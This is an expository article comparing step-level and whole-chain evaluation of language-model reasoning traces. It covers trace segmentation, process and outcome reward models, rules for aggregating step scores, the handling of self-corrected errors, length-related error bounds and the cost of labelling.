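# Step-level versus whole-chain evaluation of reasoning traces in language and vision-language models

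## What can be scored in a reasoning trace?

Language models do better on hard questions when they write out their steps before answering, a technique called chain-of-thought reasoning. The text between the question and the final answer is the reasoning trace. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, also produce traces. Developers evaluate traces to filter training data, reward a model during reinforcement learning, choose among several attempts at one question, and find where a model goes wrong.

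A step-level score is a judgement of one segment of the trace, given the question and some or all of the rest. A whole-chain score is a single judgement of the complete trace, made without adding up step scores. The choice between them matters more as traces get longer. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes traces of tens to hundreds of interdependent steps, in which one bad step can spoil everything after it.

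### Three reports on one trace

The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) divides a piece of reasoning into a query, a trace and an answer. The query is the entire input, including any retrieved documents. Suppose the query is "There are three boxes of 12 pens, and the owner gives away 5. How many are left?" and a model writes five steps in response.

1. 3 × 12 = 36, so there are 36 pens at the start.
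2. 36 − 5 = 29, so 29 pens are left.
3. But 29 + 5 is 34, not 36.
4. The subtraction should read 36 − 5 = 31.
5. The answer is 31.

An answer check compares the 31 in step 5 with a reference answer and marks it correct, regardless of what the first four steps say. A step judge reports an error at step 2. A whole-chain judge returns one verdict on all five steps, probably a favourable one because step 4 corrects the error. Instructions that forbid any false statement could make that verdict unfavourable. The three results are compatible because the answer is right, step 2 is wrong, and the argument as a whole corrects the mistake.

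An answer check and a whole-chain judgement both give one result per trace, but only the whole-chain judgement takes the working into account. The answer check is usually a small program that needs a reference or a specification. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, give its typical forms as a comparison with the known solution in mathematics or a set of unit tests for code. A whole-chain judge can assess a trace when no reference answer is available, and can mark down a correct answer that rests on bad reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that checks on outcomes alone cannot separate a system that builds sound steps from one that exploits shortcuts. That difference matters when people use the trace itself, for teaching or debugging, or when an agent acts on an intermediate step.

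On hard problems, solutions that reach the correct final answer often contain an error. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts marked the earliest error in 3,400 model-written solutions to mathematics problems. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained an error on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. The share was 18.8% on the harder MATH set, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Because the experts marked only the earliest error, these figures include both traces that later repair the mistake, as the pens trace does, and traces whose argument remains invalid.

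Scoring every step by whether the final answer is correct rewards wrong steps in some solutions and penalizes right steps in others. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 1,000 solutions from one 8-billion-parameter model, 18.2% of the steps in solutions with correct answers were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in solutions with incorrect answers were right.

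### Cutting the trace

Unlike the pens trace, most real traces are not split into numbered lines, so someone has to decide where each step ends. According to Wang and colleagues, the vast majority of published work puts a boundary at every blank line. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) defends this practice by citing PRM800K, a large dataset of human step labels whose steps were separated by line breaks, but concedes that direct validation of any splitting method remains limited.

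Where a model puts blank lines depends on its writing style as much as on its logic. Zheng and colleagues found that some models used many blank lines, which produced short and logically incomplete steps, while others used few and put several steps into one long paragraph. Wang and colleagues add that a blank line can fall in the middle of a code snippet, a multi-line derivation or a list of cases, so they split at a blank line only if the text before it ends a sentence.

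Splitting a trace at every sentence gives finer steps, but some sentences, such as "Let us consider this approach", make no checkable claim. A step judge would have no basis for marking them right or wrong. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) treats each sentence as a step, so it needs a classifier to set these sentences aside.

A language model can also split a trace into steps. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues removed all the line breaks from solutions and asked a 72-billion-parameter model to insert new ones so that each paragraph would hold one complete step. The model altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of the solutions, and they discarded any whose final answer had changed. Those solutions were short, and Wang and colleagues distrust the method on long traces because the boundaries shift from one run to the next and the model may rewrite the text.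 The segmentation prompt in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) requires the pieces, joined in order, to reproduce the original trace character for character, which addresses the rewriting but not the unstable boundaries.

Simple rules can split a reasoning trace into steps much as a language model would, at least when the rules are tailored to the model that wrote the trace. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a parser that splits traces at transition words and merges very short pieces. On 545 traces from one model answering graduate-level science questions, the parser produced about 62 segments per trace. Of these segments, 91.5% matched GPT-5 Mini's segmentation, and 8.4% combined steps that GPT-5 Mini had separated. However, each model needs its own word list, and the reference segmentation also comes from a model.

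*AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides traces into steps by the model's confidence instead of by punctuation. It cuts where the model gave a low probability to the token (a word or word fragment) it wrote, with a threshold that makes about 2% of tokens into boundaries. The reasoning is that a low probability marks a real decision. The model was especially confident at line breaks, while low-confidence points tended to fall inside mathematical expressions, at the choice of a noun, or at the final answer. A step scorer trained on these steps picked better solutions than earlier open scorers in three of four mathematics comparisons, and its training data cost less than 70% as much to build. The scorers also differed in their training problems, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to how the steps were divided.

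Vision-language work uses much the same methods to split traces into steps. *PDCR* (2026) lists three: training the model to write in a fixed format with marked steps, splitting by confidence, and splitting at line breaks or sentence ends. The fixed format makes splitting trivial but requires an extra round of training.

The way a trace is divided into steps can change its score. If the pens trace is split into two paragraphs, with steps 1 and 2 in the first and steps 3 to 5 in the second, the error moves from the second of five steps to the first of two, and the correct multiplication is marked wrong along with the faulty subtraction. Putting steps 2, 3 and 4 in one paragraph instead places the mistake and its repair in the same step, which a judge could reasonably pass. With no boundaries, the step judge becomes a whole-chain judge. Smaller steps also create more chances for a false alarm,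 since a judge could wrongly flag a flawless trace at any of 62 steps if it is divided into 62, but at only five if it is divided into five.

For the same reason, results from different benchmarks do not measure the same skill. Solutions in *ProcessBench* average between five and nine steps. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) introduces DeltaBench, whose traces average 4,418 tokens in 16 sections, or roughly 276 tokens a section. Finding the right section in DeltaBench therefore still leaves a long paragraph to search. Wang and colleagues score their system on each benchmark's own boundaries, which keeps the comparison with human labels fair but does not show how well the system performs when it sets the boundaries itself.

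### Labels, reading and verdicts

Descriptions of evaluators often conflate three choices: what the training labels cover, how much of the trace the evaluator reads, and how many verdicts it returns.

An outcome label records whether the final answer is correct. A step label, also called a process label, records whether one step is correct, but its meaning becomes ambiguous after the first mistake. If step 2 of a solution wrongly finds x = 2, later steps may apply the rules of algebra perfectly to the wrong number. Zheng and colleagues avoid having to label these later steps by asking only for first-error localisation, meaning the position of the earliest incorrect step, or a report that there is none. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) instead labels each prefix, which is the question plus all steps up to a given point, and counts a prefix as wrong once it contains any error. On the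 pens trace, labels for isolated steps would be right, wrong, right, right, right, while prefix labels would be right, wrong, wrong, wrong, wrong, despite the repair in step 4.

An outcome reward model (ORM) is trained on outcome labels and gives a complete trace one score. It takes the full trace as input, as Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) stress in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, although some papers describe it as looking only at the answer. To test whether ORMs use the working, they took traces with a wrong step but a correct answer, kept the last step, and replaced all the others with steps from unrelated traces. A model that had only memorised which answers go with which questions should have scored as well as before. The ORMs did markedly worse, and the larger ones lost more than the smaller ones.

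The number of verdicts is independent of both. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* trains a step scorer from outcome labels alone, so the training procedure has to determine which step is at fault. Another option is to read an outcome-trained model's score at the end of every step. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) does this on *ProcessBench*, using the change in score from one step to the next to classify each step as correct or not. An ordinary ORM may be poorly suited to this. In two worked cases in *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), an ORM's step-by-step scores fluctuated and tracked the correctness of the steps badly. Two cases are thin evidence, but the result is unsurprising, since ordinary ORM training doesn't require meaningful scores partway through a solution.

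### Reward models and judges

A reward model scores text, and is named for its use as the source of reward in reinforcement learning. Besides outcome reward models (ORMs), there are process reward models (PRMs), which are trained on step labels and score each step. Either type can be discriminative, giving a number directly, or generative, writing a critique before its verdict. Generative reward models are also called generative verifiers. Lee and colleagues built all four combinations under one protocol.

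The discriminative ORM reads the question and all T steps and gives a probability p that the answer is correct. With an outcome label y of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, training minimises the cross-entropy loss

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

For the pens trace, y is 1, so a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The formula has no term for the wrong subtraction in step 2.

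The discriminative PRM applies the same loss to each prefix, with the step label in place of y, and averages over the steps up to and including the first wrong one. Later steps are left out because most researchers in this area assume that every step after an error is also wrong. On the pens trace, only steps 1 and 2 would contribute to the loss, so the PRM would learn nothing from the repair. In use, the PRM scores each step, and a separate rule, such as taking the lowest score, combines the step scores into one score for the chain.

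A generative ORM writes a critique of the solution, then says "Yes" or "No" to whether the answer is correct. Its score is the probability it gives to "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 yield 0.75. Lee and colleagues average this score over several sampled critiques, 16 in their mathematics experiments. Because there is no existing set of correct critiques to train on, they have an existing model write many and keep those whose verdict agrees with the outcome label. This filter can keep critiques that reach the right verdict for a bad reason.

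A generative PRM generates a verdict on each step in turn and stops at the first one it finds incorrect. It then generates a verdict on whether the whole solution is correct, which in the training examples is "Yes" only when every step has passed. Given the pens trace, a generative PRM working as designed would approve step 1, reject step 2 and reject the solution, even though the answer is 31.

An LLM judge, sometimes called a critic model, is a general language model prompted to evaluate a trace, with no special training for that task. Lee and Hockenmaier list three common tasks for these judges: decide whether the whole trace is correct, find its first wrong step, or judge one step given the query and the steps before it. The judges in *Reasoning Jury* receive the problem, the entire trace with numbered steps, and the final solution, and return a list of defects, each with the steps it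 concerns, its severity and the supporting evidence.

| Evaluator | Training labels | What it reads | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check | None | Final answer and a reference | One result |
| Discriminative ORM | Outcome labels | Question and full trace | One score |
| Discriminative PRM | Step labels | Question and trace up to each step | One score per step |
| Generative ORM | Outcome labels, as a filter on critiques | Question and full trace | A critique and one verdict |
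| Generative PRM | Step labels, as a filter on critiques | Question and full trace | Step verdicts up to the first error, then a final verdict |
| LLM judge | None for this task | Whatever the prompt supplies | Whatever the prompt requests |

These scores are often used for best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N solutions to the same question, the evaluator scores each, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Four solutions to the pens problem, for example, might give the answers 31, 29, 31 and 41. The system can't check these against a reference answer, because a user who had one would not need the model. An evaluator does well on a best-of-N test if it ranks a solution with a correct answer first, whether or not it can identify what is wrong with the others.

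### What makes a step good

"Correct" can mean several things when judging a reasoning trace. The published version of Lee and Hockenmaier's survey, from November 2025, groups the field's criteria into four categories: factuality, validity, coherence and utility. An earlier version called factuality "groundedness", a term that is still common.

Factuality concerns whether the facts in a step are true. Groundedness is narrower and concerns whether the step accurately reflects the query. A trace that began with four boxes of pens would not be grounded because it misstates the query, even if the arithmetic that followed were correct.

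Validity means that a step contains no reasoning errors. In work on factual questions, this usually means that the step follows from earlier ones, or at least does not contradict them. In mathematics, it usually means that the calculation or deduction is correct, so a step that states 36 − 5 = 29 is invalid.

A step is coherent if earlier steps have supplied what it needs. Without step 1 of the pens trace, the 36 in step 2 would be unexplained, although a reader could still derive it from the question. Step 2 would then be incoherent but still valid. Lee and Hockenmaier admit that this judgement is subjective. They cite a dataset of science explanations in which one group of annotators marked a trivial statement as necessary and another marked it as unnecessary.

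Utility is how much a step contributes to reaching the correct final answer, and researchers measure it in two ways. One is progress along a known solution. The other is value, the probability of reaching the correct answer from that point on, which Monte Carlo labels estimate by sampling continuations. The two measures can give different results for the same step. Step 3 of the pens trace, the observation that 29 + 5 is 34, appears in no textbook solution and so counts as no progress, but it may considerably raise the chance of ending at 31. Step 2 is invalid, but a model that often corrects its own errors might still reach 31 from there most of the time, so the step could receive a passing value label.

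Process reward models (PRMs) can be trained to score either a step's validity or its value, and the scores look the same. A score of 0.9 means that the step is probably sound if the PRM was trained on correctness labels, but that the final answer will probably be right if it was trained on value labels.

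## How do step scores become a score for the whole chain?

A process reward model (PRM) scores every step, but accepting, rejecting or ranking a trace requires a single score. Turning the step scores into one score is called aggregation. For a trace of T steps with scores s₁ to s_T, each between 0 and 1, four rules are common. The minimum takes the lowest score, the product multiplies all the scores, the mean averages them, and the last-step rule uses only s_T.

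Suppose a PRM scores the five steps of the pens trace 0.97, 0.10, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.96. Step 2, which states that 36 − 5 = 29, gets the low score. The last two scores are for the step that corrects this error and the step that gives the correct answer, 31.

| Rule | Formula | Score for the pens trace | Verdict at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | min(s₁, …, s_T) | 0.10 | Reject |
| Product | s₁ × s₂ × … × s_T | about 0.08 | Reject |
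| Mean | (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T) / T | 0.776 | Accept |
| Last step | s_T | 0.96 | Accept |

The step scores are the same in every row, so the choice of rule alone decides whether the trace passes.

### Choosing a rule

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), the OpenAI paper that released the PRM800K labels, defines a solution's score as the probability that every step is correct and computes it by multiplying the step scores. Strictly, the product equals that probability only if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are correct.

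The product falls as a trace gets longer, even if no step looks suspicious. If every step scores 0.97, the product is 0.86 for five steps and 0.30 for 40, while the minimum stays at 0.97. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge a slight bias against longer solutions, but it did little harm to their results. When they chose among 1,860 solutions per problem, selecting by the product gave a correct answer 78.2% of the time, and selecting by the minimum 77.6%. The mean, by contrast, dilutes a serious error in a long trace. One step at 0.10 among 39 at 0.97 still gives a mean of 0.95. The geometric mean, which is the T-th root of the product of T step scores, removes the penalty for length, and *Grounding the Score* (2026) uses it for vision-language models.

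The right rule also depends on what the step scores mean. A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels, which scores a step's value, might give the steps of a flawless solution to a hard problem 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.98. The product is only 0.22 because the early scores reflect how much work remained, not errors in the steps. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that value scores should not be multiplied because they depend on one another, and that the last score already accounts for the whole solution. In their best-of-eight tests, the last-step rule clearly beat the product and the minimum for several PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels. For PRMs trained on labels from humans or a language-model judge, the product and the minimum beat the last-step rule. *SPARE* (2025), which labels steps by comparing them with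 a reference solution, also did best with the last step, and its PRMs sometimes did worse than an outcome reward model (ORM) when they used the minimum or product.

A PRM that reports only its last score behaves much like an ORM, and Zhang and colleagues concede that this departs from the purpose of a PRM. Using the lowest step score for the whole chain can unintentionally have the same effect. For four open PRMs they examined, the final step, which usually contains the answer, had the lowest score in more than 40% of responses.

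The choice of rule has mattered less in other studies. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared the last step with the product on solutions from three generators and found average differences of 0.1, 1.0 and 0 points. In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025), the mean slightly outperformed the minimum, but the paper keeps the minimum as its default on the principle that one error invalidates a proof. Lee and colleagues compared all four rules on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-choice questions in 14 subjects. When their discriminative PRM chose among 16 solutions from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the minimum and product both reached 64.9% accuracy, the last step 64.2% and the mean 63.6%. The gap between the best and worst rules was 2.5 points with a weaker generator.

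These are all tests of ranking. A rule that lowers every candidate's score by a similar amount leaves the order unchanged, so the product and the mean can select the same solution even when only one of them gives it a score above a given threshold. The choice of rule matters more when a system must accept or reject a single trace.

### Steps after the first mistake

If every step after an error is labeled wrong, the minimum and the last-step rule always give the same result. For example, a five-step trace with its first mistake at step 3 has the labels 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, so the minimum, the product and the last label are all 0. Most training data for process reward models (PRMs) follows this convention.

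The convention of stopping at the first error began as a way to save labelling effort. Lightman and colleagues had labellers follow it for most of PRM800K, which kept the effort close to that of judging whole solutions. It also kept the comparison with outcome labels simple, because the step labels added only the position of the first mistake. Neither reason implies that later steps are wrong. Zhang and colleagues go further and delete the steps after an error from their training data, because they argue that the validity of those steps no longer matters and that they might confuse the model. The PRM in *Linking Process to Outcome* is designed so that its reward drops at the first error and stays low to the end of the trace.

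School examiners often do the opposite, awarding marks for "error carried forward". Suppose the pens question also asked what the remaining pens are worth at $2 each, and a student who had written 29 answered $58. An examiner who allows this deducts marks for the subtraction but gives full credit for the multiplication, while a strict examiner marks both wrong.

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) explicitly reject carried-forward credit. Their benchmark contains 200 model-written solutions to problems from recent mathematical olympiads. They count a step as wrong if it contains a mistake or derives from one, and a solution as wrong if any step is wrong, in line with competitions that give full marks only for a complete proof. By this standard, 58% of the 1,860 steps were correct, but a much smaller share of whole solutions were. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, got more than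 half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely correct.

Language-model graders can be more lenient than human experts. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared model grades with expert grades on 224 answers from real high-school exams. Gemini 3 Pro differed from the experts by at least two points on 64 of them. In 26 of those cases, they disagreed about how severe an error was, and the model often gave follow-through credit for missing reasoning. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a similar failure in a proof that applies Hall's theorem, a result about matching, to a graph that the student had defined wrongly. A grader that adds up credit item by item rewards the use of the theorem, even though the theorem can't be applied to a graph that makes no sense. Sampling the same grader repeatedly did not help, because its grades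 clustered around the same mistake.

Some schemes fall between these two. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, marks a later step wrong only if it uses the earlier error as a premise. If a model falsely reports a dog bark and then picks an answer because of the bark, both steps are wrong, but a step that only restates the situation can still be marked correct. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) labels inherited mistakes "accumulation error" to separate them from new ones. Both schemes require working out which earlier steps each step relies on, which is more work than finding the first error.

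### Traces that correct themselves

The strict convention is reasonable for a trace that builds on its mistake. In the pens trace, however, steps 4 and 5 do not use the incorrect value 29. Marking them wrong because they come after step 2 means the last step is labeled incorrect even though it gives the correct answer.

In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) measured how often existing PRMs judged solutions correct in two sets, all with correct final answers. In one set every step was right, and in the other the model made a mistake and later fixed it.

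| PRM | No errors | Corrected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

Whether the lower figures count as failures depends on what the score is for. The PRM should flag the faulty step if a teacher is using it to find mistakes, but accept the solution if a system is using it to choose an answer.

Two papers from January 2026 treat corrected errors differently. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) labels a step incorrect if a later step had to fix it, even when the final answer is right. This corrects Monte Carlo labels that mark a faulty step as correct because the model usually recovers from it. *InT* (2026) looks for the first "critical" error in a failed solution, where a replacement step is needed, and excludes errors that the trace later corrects. The pens trace therefore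 has an incorrect step under the first definition but no critical error under the second. The definitions are compatible, but taking the minimum over labels of the first kind would reject the trace.

### False alarms in long chains

If a rule rejects a trace for any bad step, a judge can cause a flawless trace to be rejected by wrongly rejecting a single step. If the judge wrongly rejects a fraction a of correct steps, and its mistakes are independent, a flawless chain of T steps passes with probability (1 − a)^T. At a = 2%, a 5-step chain passes about 90% of the time and a 40-step chain about 45%. Traces on graduate-level science questions averaged 62 steps when split by one parser, and a flawless chain of that length would pass about 29% of the time. For a flawless 40-step chain to pass 90% of the time, the judge could wrongly reject only about 0.26% of correct steps, or one in 380.

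This arithmetic applies when a chain is accepted or rejected by comparing its minimum step score with a threshold. It also applies to a generative PRM that stops at the first step it rejects. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses this recipe, and Lee and colleagues followed it. The mean is much less sensitive, because one false alarm among 40 steps barely changes it, and the last-step rule depends only on the judgement of the final step.

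Assuming that a judge's false alarms are independent is pessimistic. If they cluster in a few traces, perhaps because the judge wrongly rejects a certain notation or misinterprets the question, more flawless traces pass. In the extreme case, where the judge rejects either every step of a flawless trace or none, 98% of flawless traces pass regardless of length.

Results from *Hard2Verify* suggest that judges' step-level errors cluster substantially. The paper reports the ordinary and harmonic means of each judge's accuracy on correct items and its accuracy on incorrect items. Together, these means determine the two accuracies, but not which is which. For GPT-5, the step-level accuracies are about 94% and 79%, so it wrongly rejected at least 5.7% of correct steps. If its errors were independent, it would pass a flawless nine-step solution, roughly the average length, at most 59% of the time.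 But when its step verdicts were combined into verdicts on whole solutions, the accuracies were about 94% and 86%, so it passed at least 86% of flawless solutions. Many of its false alarms must therefore have fallen on correct steps in solutions that also contained a real error and should have been rejected anyway.

Trained PRMs can also have length biases that do not come from aggregation. Liu and colleagues describe CoLD, a training method that counters such a bias with an explicit length penalty and a learned estimate of the bias.

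### The length theorems

Lee and colleagues prove theorems that formalize the intuition about long chains. They bound the log-error, which is the difference between the logarithm of the predicted probability that the answer is correct and the logarithm of the true probability. A log-error of 0.7 in either direction means that the prediction is off by a factor of about two.

Their argument starts from the assumption that a correct final step implies that all earlier steps are correct. The true probability of a correct answer is then a product u₁ × u₂ × … × u_T, where u_t is the chance that step t is right given that all earlier steps are. The PRM estimates each factor and multiplies its estimates. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the PRM's log-error is the sum of T step errors. Lee and colleagues then assume the following about the random part of those errors:

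- Averaged over the steps, the variance is at least σ², a positive constant that does not depend on T.
- Errors more than k steps apart are uncorrelated, and the covariance of closer pairs is never below −ρ.
- σ² is greater than 2kρ, so that neighbouring errors cannot cancel out completely.

They also keep all probabilities away from 0 and 1 so that the logarithms stay finite. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the sum of the covariances. The variances contribute at least σ²T, and the covariances subtract at most 2kρT, so

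expected squared log-error of the PRM ≥ (σ² − 2kρ)T.

For example, with σ² = 0.04, k = 2 and ρ = 0.005, the bound is 0.1 for 5 steps and 0.8 for 40, so the typical prediction would be off by a factor of at least 1.4 for 5 steps and 2.4 for 40. For a generative PRM, sampling a critique adds noise with variance τ² at each step, which raises the bound to (σ² + τ² − 2kρ)T. With one more assumption about how the critiques' scores vary, another theorem shows linear growth for the average over many sampled critiques.

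An ORM makes one prediction for the whole trace, so it has no step errors to add up. Lee and colleagues assume that the variance of its log-error has a ceiling V that does not depend on T. If B is its average squared bias, then

expected squared log-error of the ORM ≤ V + B.

The PRM theorem is more informative than the ORM theorem because it derives growth from assumptions about individual steps. The ORM theorem nearly restates its premise, since it assumes that the noise does not grow with length and that the bias is constant. An ORM that is less accurate on long traces than on short ones would violate these assumptions, and the proof does not rule this out.

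The variance floor is also questionable. Lee and colleagues average it over the steps to allow for some trivial ones, but a long chain might consist mostly of trivial steps. Cutting one argument into 40 pieces instead of 5 could make each piece easier to judge and lower σ², so the error might not grow eightfold.

The theorems also assume that the PRM multiplies its step scores, but the discriminative PRM in the main experiments takes the minimum, for which errors do not add up in this way. And a large log-error does not necessarily produce a bad ranking, because an error shared by all the candidates leaves their order unchanged. The paper's claim about practice therefore rests mainly on its experiments.

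### Recovered errors, shuffled steps and chain length

The first experiment uses *ProcessBench* traces that reach the correct answer despite at least one incorrect step. Lee and colleagues call these "aha" traces, and they make up 15.3% of the cases. Each evaluator predicted whether the final answer was correct. The PRMs did particularly badly on these traces, and the ORMs did better. Increasing model size from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters improved the ORMs' predictions but worsened the PRMs', possibly because a larger PRM learns the strict convention more faithfully.

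The result has two weaknesses as evidence about recovery. First, *ProcessBench* does not separate traces that repair an error from those that reach the right answer by luck, and a PRM should arguably reject the lucky ones. Second, every trace in the set has a correct answer, so an evaluator that accepted everything would get a perfect score, and part of the ORMs' advantage could come from leniency.

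Looser training labels do not explain why the ORMs accepted more of the traces containing an error than the PRMs did. For the mathematics experiments, Lee and colleagues trained the ORMs using the human step labels, counting a solution as correct only if every step was, rather than checking whether the final answer matched a reference. The ORMs' labels were therefore as strict as the PRMs'.

In the shuffling test described earlier, which used these same "aha" traces, the ORMs did much worse once unrelated steps replaced the working. This helps to rule out indiscriminate leniency, but it does not show that the scores depend on the correction of an error, because an ORM could give a trace of unrelated steps a low score just for being incoherent. A narrower test would remove only the correction, such as steps 3 and 4 of the pens trace, and check whether the score drops.

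The length experiment sorts MMLU-Pro traces into eight groups, from 1–2 steps up to 14–162. As traces got longer, both kinds of PRM became considerably worse, relative to the ORMs, at predicting whether the answer was correct. Lee and colleagues also correlated the average number of steps in each of the 14 subjects with how much each evaluator improved on majority voting, which picks the most common answer.

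| Evaluator | Correlation with average chain length |
|---|---|
| Discriminative ORM | 0.316 |
| Generative ORM | 0.399 |
| Discriminative PRM | −0.058 |
| Generative PRM | −0.608 |

With only 14 subjects, a correlation needs to exceed about 0.53 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only the generative PRM's does. The discriminative PRM's correlation is practically zero, so this comparison gives no sign that longer chains hurt it.

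The generative PRM's decline may also be caused by the filter on its training data. The filter keeps a critique only if its step verdicts match the step labels, and long traces fail more often. On MMLU-Pro, 28.0% of traces passed, against 51.1% for the generative ORM, which has only one verdict to match. The generative PRM was therefore trained on shorter traces than it was tested on, and its improvement over majority voting tended to be smaller in subjects where this length mismatch was larger (a correlation of −0.625). Relaxing the filter raised the pass rate to 45.5%, but much of the mismatch remained and accuracy barely changed. The experiments do not separate the effect of this mismatch from that of the error accumulation described by the theorems.

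### PRMs that recognise corrections

Another possible reason the PRMs struggle with long traces is the first-error convention in their labels. The MMLU-Pro labels in this study came from *VersaPRM* (2025), which prompted a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for only the position of the earliest bad step. Any later correction therefore went unrecorded, even though the prompt stated that a good step can correct a prior mistake.

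For a PRM trained to recognise corrections, the theorems' first assumption fails. The labels for the pens trace would be right, wrong, right, right, right, so a correct last step would no longer imply that the earlier ones were correct, and the probability of a correct answer would no longer be the product of the step probabilities. The last step's score would be the natural chain score because it reflects the argument after any repairs. It is a single prediction made after reading the whole trace, so there are no step errors to add up. If its noise and bias stay bounded, as Lee and colleagues assume for ORMs, the same constant bound applies. Multiplying the step scores would bring back the linear growth and the rejection of the pens trace, so the growth comes from the aggregation rule and not from training on step labels alone.

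Yang and colleagues built a PRM of this kind in 2025. They gave a language-model judge two rules for labelling the steps after a mistake. A step that builds on the mistake is incorrect ("error propagation"), while a step that corrects it or starts a new, error-free approach is correct ("error cessation"). They collected 1.7 million training samples this way, trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on them, and used its last-step score to rank solutions.

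Their PRM labelled steps more accurately than five other PRMs, with an F1 score (which balances precision and recall) of 0.83 against 0.77 for the next best. It reached 81.6% against 77.8% when choosing among 64 solutions to each problem in MATH500, a 500-problem test set. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, it tied with an older PRM at 26.7%. The step-level lead is probably partly due to the test labels, which presumably credit corrections that the other PRMs had learned to ignore. The comparison included only PRMs, so it does not show whether recognising corrections closes the gap with ORMs on long traces.

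ReasonFlux-PRM, another 2025 model, handles long traces by adding a judgement of the whole chain to the step scores. According to Liu and colleagues, it trains on step-level rewards for the quality and coherence of individual steps and on a trajectory-level reward for the overall strategy. Its 7-billion-parameter version had a balanced accuracy of only 55.9% on whole solutions in *Hard2Verify*, where guessing would give 50%. That benchmark uses difficult competition problems graded under the strict convention, so the result is little evidence of how well the model handles corrections. Not all newer PRMs have moved in this direction. The prefix labels in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, from June 2026, still give no credit for a repair.

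## What does each kind of label and score cost?

An outcome label costs almost nothing once a question has a reference answer, since the same reference works for any number of traces. Human step labels don't get cheaper this way, because someone has to read every new trace. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues trained their outcome reward model (ORM) on 100 automatically checked solutions per problem, which gave it about ten times as much training data as the human-labelled set for their process reward model (PRM).

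### Labelling PRM800K by hand

Those human labels make up PRM800K. Labellers read model-written solutions to problems from the MATH set and marked each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step was correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step also made progress towards the solution, and every other step was negative. The labellers knew the correct final answer, which could help them notice their own misunderstandings. They were not shown a worked solution, because it might have biased them towards one method.

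In the first phase, labellers judged several alternative next steps at each point of a solution, and could write their own if all of them were bad. This was slow, the alternatives were often repetitive, and some solutions contained sensible steps that made no progress. The first phase produced about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the dataset. In the second phase, the model wrote whole solutions in advance and labellers stopped at the first negative step.

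The second phase also used cheap outcome labels to choose which solutions would get expensive human labels. In each of ten rounds, the current PRM ranked the solutions that had wrong final answers, and labellers received those it rated highest. The PRM must have scored at least one step wrongly in each of these. Lightman and colleagues estimate that choosing solutions this way makes labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random. They couldn't afford to test this with people, so the estimate comes from a smaller experiment in which a large PRM supplied the labels.

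Quality control raised the cost of labelling. Before the second phase, each labeller had to mark 30 test questions and agree with the researchers on at least 75% of them. Each round then included another 10 to 20 check problems. The raw dataset has 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. Before training, the researchers removed roughly a quarter of these labels, which came from quality checks or from steps that labellers could not finish judging. About 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained.

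### Proofs have no cheap outcome label

Step labels take far more time on harder problems. Pandit and colleagues needed more than 500 hours of human work to label 1,860 steps in 200 olympiad solutions for their 2025 benchmark, *Hard2Verify*. That is at least 16 minutes a step and 2.5 hours a solution, including review. On average, a solution took 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review, and the longest took up to four hours. At those averages, 200 solutions would take 510 hours, which is consistent with the reported total, so the 63 minutes probably covers all three rounds of review.

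Of the 52 annotators, 35 had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. They could consult the official solutions and use the internet, mathematical software and language models. Unlike most PRM800K labellers, they had to judge every step, including those after the first error. At 16 minutes each, 800,000 step labels would take about 215,000 hours, or more than a century of full-time work for one person. PRM800K's problems were much easier, so its labellers presumably worked much faster.

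Most of the *Hard2Verify* samples (78.5%) are responses to open-ended problems, many of which ask for a proof. A proof has no short final answer for a program to compare with a reference, and matching it against the official proof would not work because a correct proof can use a different argument. Someone has to read the proof to check whether it is correct.

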